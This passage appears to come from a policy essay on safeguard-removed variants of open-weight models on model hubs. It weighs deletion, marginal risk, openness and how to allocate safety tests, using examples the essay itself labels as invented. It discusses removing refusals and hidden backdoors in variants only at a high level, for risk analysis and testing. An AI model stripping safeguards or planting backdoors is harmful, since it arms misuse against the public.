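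### How much deleting a variant changes

People who make or study tools for removing safeguards don't all think hubs should delete the modified models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of these tools and spoke to Stokel-Walker, calls safety training "censorship" and argues that removing it doesn't mean anyone will use the model for harm. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

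Security specialists worry more about access. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing a model to everyone with the safeguards already removed creates a further risk. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, a company that sells protection against cyberattacks, warns that AI capabilities close to the best are now available to anyone, whatever their intentions. Neither cites data on how many attackers rely on ready-made variants.

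According to Tse and colleagues, the two groups of users are connected because a professional team can strip out the safeguards once and share the result. People who couldn't have done the work themselves then only need to download it.

A simple model shows what these views disagree about. Let $N$ be the number of people who want to misuse a variant, $s$ the share who could make it themselves, and $m$ the share of the rest who would find another copy. If a hub deletes the variant, the number who lose access is

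$$N(1 - s)(1 - m)$$

Suppose 1,000 people want the variant and 10 per cent could make their own. If 90 per cent of the other 900 would find another copy, the deletion stops 90 people. If only 20 per cent would, it stops 720. If better tools then let half of the 1,000 make their own, and still only 20 per cent of the rest would find another copy, it stops 400. These numbers are invented, but a deletion can achieve a lot or almost nothing, depending on how many people can find or make a substitute.

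Deleting one of the hundreds of safeguard-removed copies of gpt-oss would make almost no difference, but if a powerful new model has only one working variant, deleting it could help until someone uploads another. Hugging Face could therefore do the most good by acting quickly on the first variants of the most capable new models, or by removing whole groups of equivalent variants together. The October removal of a single GLM-5.3 variant probably did little, because similar ones stayed up.

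The danger added by sharing a variant also depends on the model's size. Small variants run on home computers, so sharing them widens access the most, but they are also the least capable. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning those models takes substantial hardware and skill. Many such groups could remove the safeguards themselves. Ready-made copies probably add the most danger when the model is mid-sized, capable enough to help with serious harm and cheap enough to run on a rented machine.

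### Added risk and what to compare it with

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If a new model gives the same help with a dangerous task as one that anyone can already download, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the task is very harmful.

OpenAI used this reasoning when it released gpt-oss. After it trained gpt-oss-120b to be harmful, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. Since those models were already public, OpenAI had a reasonable case that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

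Petropoulos and colleagues object that this comparison is "a moving target". Each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in danger. If each new model made serious harm 5 per cent more likely than the last one did, ten releases would raise the likelihood by

$$1.05^{10} - 1 \approx 63\%$$

No single developer would have added more than 5 per cent. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change the release threshold.

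The choice of baseline can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a closed model contains as much information about pathogens as an open one, but it refuses nearly every dangerous question and its developer bans people who keep asking. Attackers can't get most of that information from the closed model, so the open one gives them something new. Comparing only the information in the two models would suggest that the open one adds nothing. A fairer baseline is what attackers can actually get, including from open-weight models without their safeguards and closed models with theirs in place. Zhang warns that suitable baselines are often hard to establish.

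Marginal risk is still a useful idea, because without it every capable model would look equally dangerous. Testers can also apply it to a variant by checking whether the variant does anything harmful that its base model can't do with its refusals removed.

### Whether openness brings enough scrutiny

The main argument for leaving models and variants in public view is that more people can examine them. Huang argues that open models can help AI advance safely and strengthen cybersecurity. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this, since it sells the chips that many organisations would use to run such models, but others make the same case. Tse and colleagues say outsiders can check developers' claims, attack a model with the same tools criminals would use, and adapt it for defence. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is one example.

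Tse and colleagues add that the benefit is "not automatic" and depends on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Testing so far supports this, since most models receive far less scrutiny than open weights allow. Outsiders have examined most of the best-known open-weight models but perhaps only a quarter of the major families, and they have directly examined almost none of the variants.

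The benefit to defenders is also uncertain. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them, often with AI tools they can't fully trust. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Firefox is an encouraging counterexample, because the defenders learned of the attacks first. But Mozilla has a security team that can respond quickly, and much software has no maintainer.

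Openness probably helps most when testers are already examining a variant and defenders can act on what they report. It offers little protection against an obscure variant that nobody examines.

### Where to send the next tests

Testers with limited time could choose models by downloads, capability, or warning signs such as labels. They could also concentrate on base models before release.

Testing the most downloaded models first protects the most users from ordinary failures, such as bias or bad advice, but the benefit of each additional test falls quickly. In Friedman's sample, the ten most downloaded models average about 2.5 per cent of downloads each, the next 90 about 0.3 per cent, and the 400 after that about 0.06 per cent. After the first ten, testers could probably do more good by choosing models another way.

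For misuse, capability is a better guide. Tse and colleagues propose matching the amount of testing to how a release compares with the best closed models:

- If the release is more capable, it needs the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- If it is about as capable, developers should use standard evaluations and share safety guidance.
- If it is well below, simpler tests and self-regulation by the industry are enough.

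By this standard, GLM-5.3 would be in the middle group at most, since CAISI estimated that it was four months behind the best American models in hacking. Yet it was more capable at hacking than any other model that anyone could download. It would make more sense to give the most intensive testing to any release that is more capable than the best open-weight model already available. Z.ai, which helped to write the framework, has an interest in how it divides the groups.

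The framework also sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the model itself and for versions others may make from it, including uncensored ones. A yellow model calls for a staged or restricted release, and a red one should not be released. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, only hubs, defenders and others can still respond. This is the best reason to test base models before release, when a bad result can still change what the developer does.

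Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation, and it may prevent little harm if another developer soon publishes an equally dangerous model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release weights only after showing that they can manage the risks, but point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A variant's label is the easiest sign of danger to check, but testing every labelled variant would mostly confirm what its uploader already advertises. Testers should look for labelled variants whose makers claim to have added capabilities, for example by training on hacking tasks, since a worst-case test of the base model can cover the rest.

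Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, offer a way to choose the test itself. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and they apply this to tests that a regulator might require:

- A suitable test gives enough information about the risk in question. It should be realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
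- A test is necessary if no less burdensome test would be at least as informative.
- It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information.

A regulator might want to test whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval needs few resources because it shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real conditions, but one that passes may still fail without it. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable results, but apparently needs the most resources. The regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the results were worrying.

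These criteria were meant for regulators, but they also rule out some tests of variants. Trying 500 random prompts isn't a suitable way to look for a rare backdoor, because the test would almost certainly miss it. Repeating a full hacking evaluation on every quantised copy of a well-tested model usually isn't necessary. For screening, testers should use a copy with the refusals removed or a task that doesn't trigger them, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

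### What 100 tests would miss

Suppose outsiders can run 100 ordinary tests on a hub of 3,000 models, with downloads spread as in Friedman's sample. The rest of the example is invented. The hub has 20 highly capable new base models, 60 variants labelled as having no safeguards, and five dangerous variants with no label. None of these 85 models is among the 100 most downloaded. A worst-case test takes as much work as three ordinary tests, and testing a dangerous variant in either way always shows that it is dangerous.

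The testers could simply test the 100 most-downloaded models, or choose 100 at random. A mixed plan would divide the work as follows:

- 10 tests on the most-downloaded models
- 60 tests' worth of work on worst-case tests of all 20 capable base models
- 20 tests on labelled variants whose makers claim to have added new abilities
- 10 tests on models chosen at random from the rest

| Plan | Share of downloads | Capable base models | Labelled variants | Chance of finding any unlabelled dangerous variant |
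|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded | 53% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0% |
| Random | 3% on average | 0.7 of 20 on average | 2 of 60 on average | 16% |
| Mixed | at least 25% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 60 | under 2% |

Testing by downloads gives the highest coverage figure but misses every model that could do serious harm. The mixed plan seems best for preventing misuse. It covers all the capable base models, and its worst-case results would also indicate how dangerous the 40 untested labelled variants could be, provided their makers hadn't added new knowledge. Testers wouldn't need to examine each variant before warning software companies about what the base models can do.

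The mixed plan would still probably miss all five of the unlabelled dangerous variants. If some of them only lack refusals, the worst-case tests at least limit how much harm they could do. If their makers trained them on new dangerous material or hid backdoors in them, those tests offer little protection. The plan also leaves 90 of the 100 most popular models untested, except any included in the random sample, so a biased or unreliable one could keep affecting many users.
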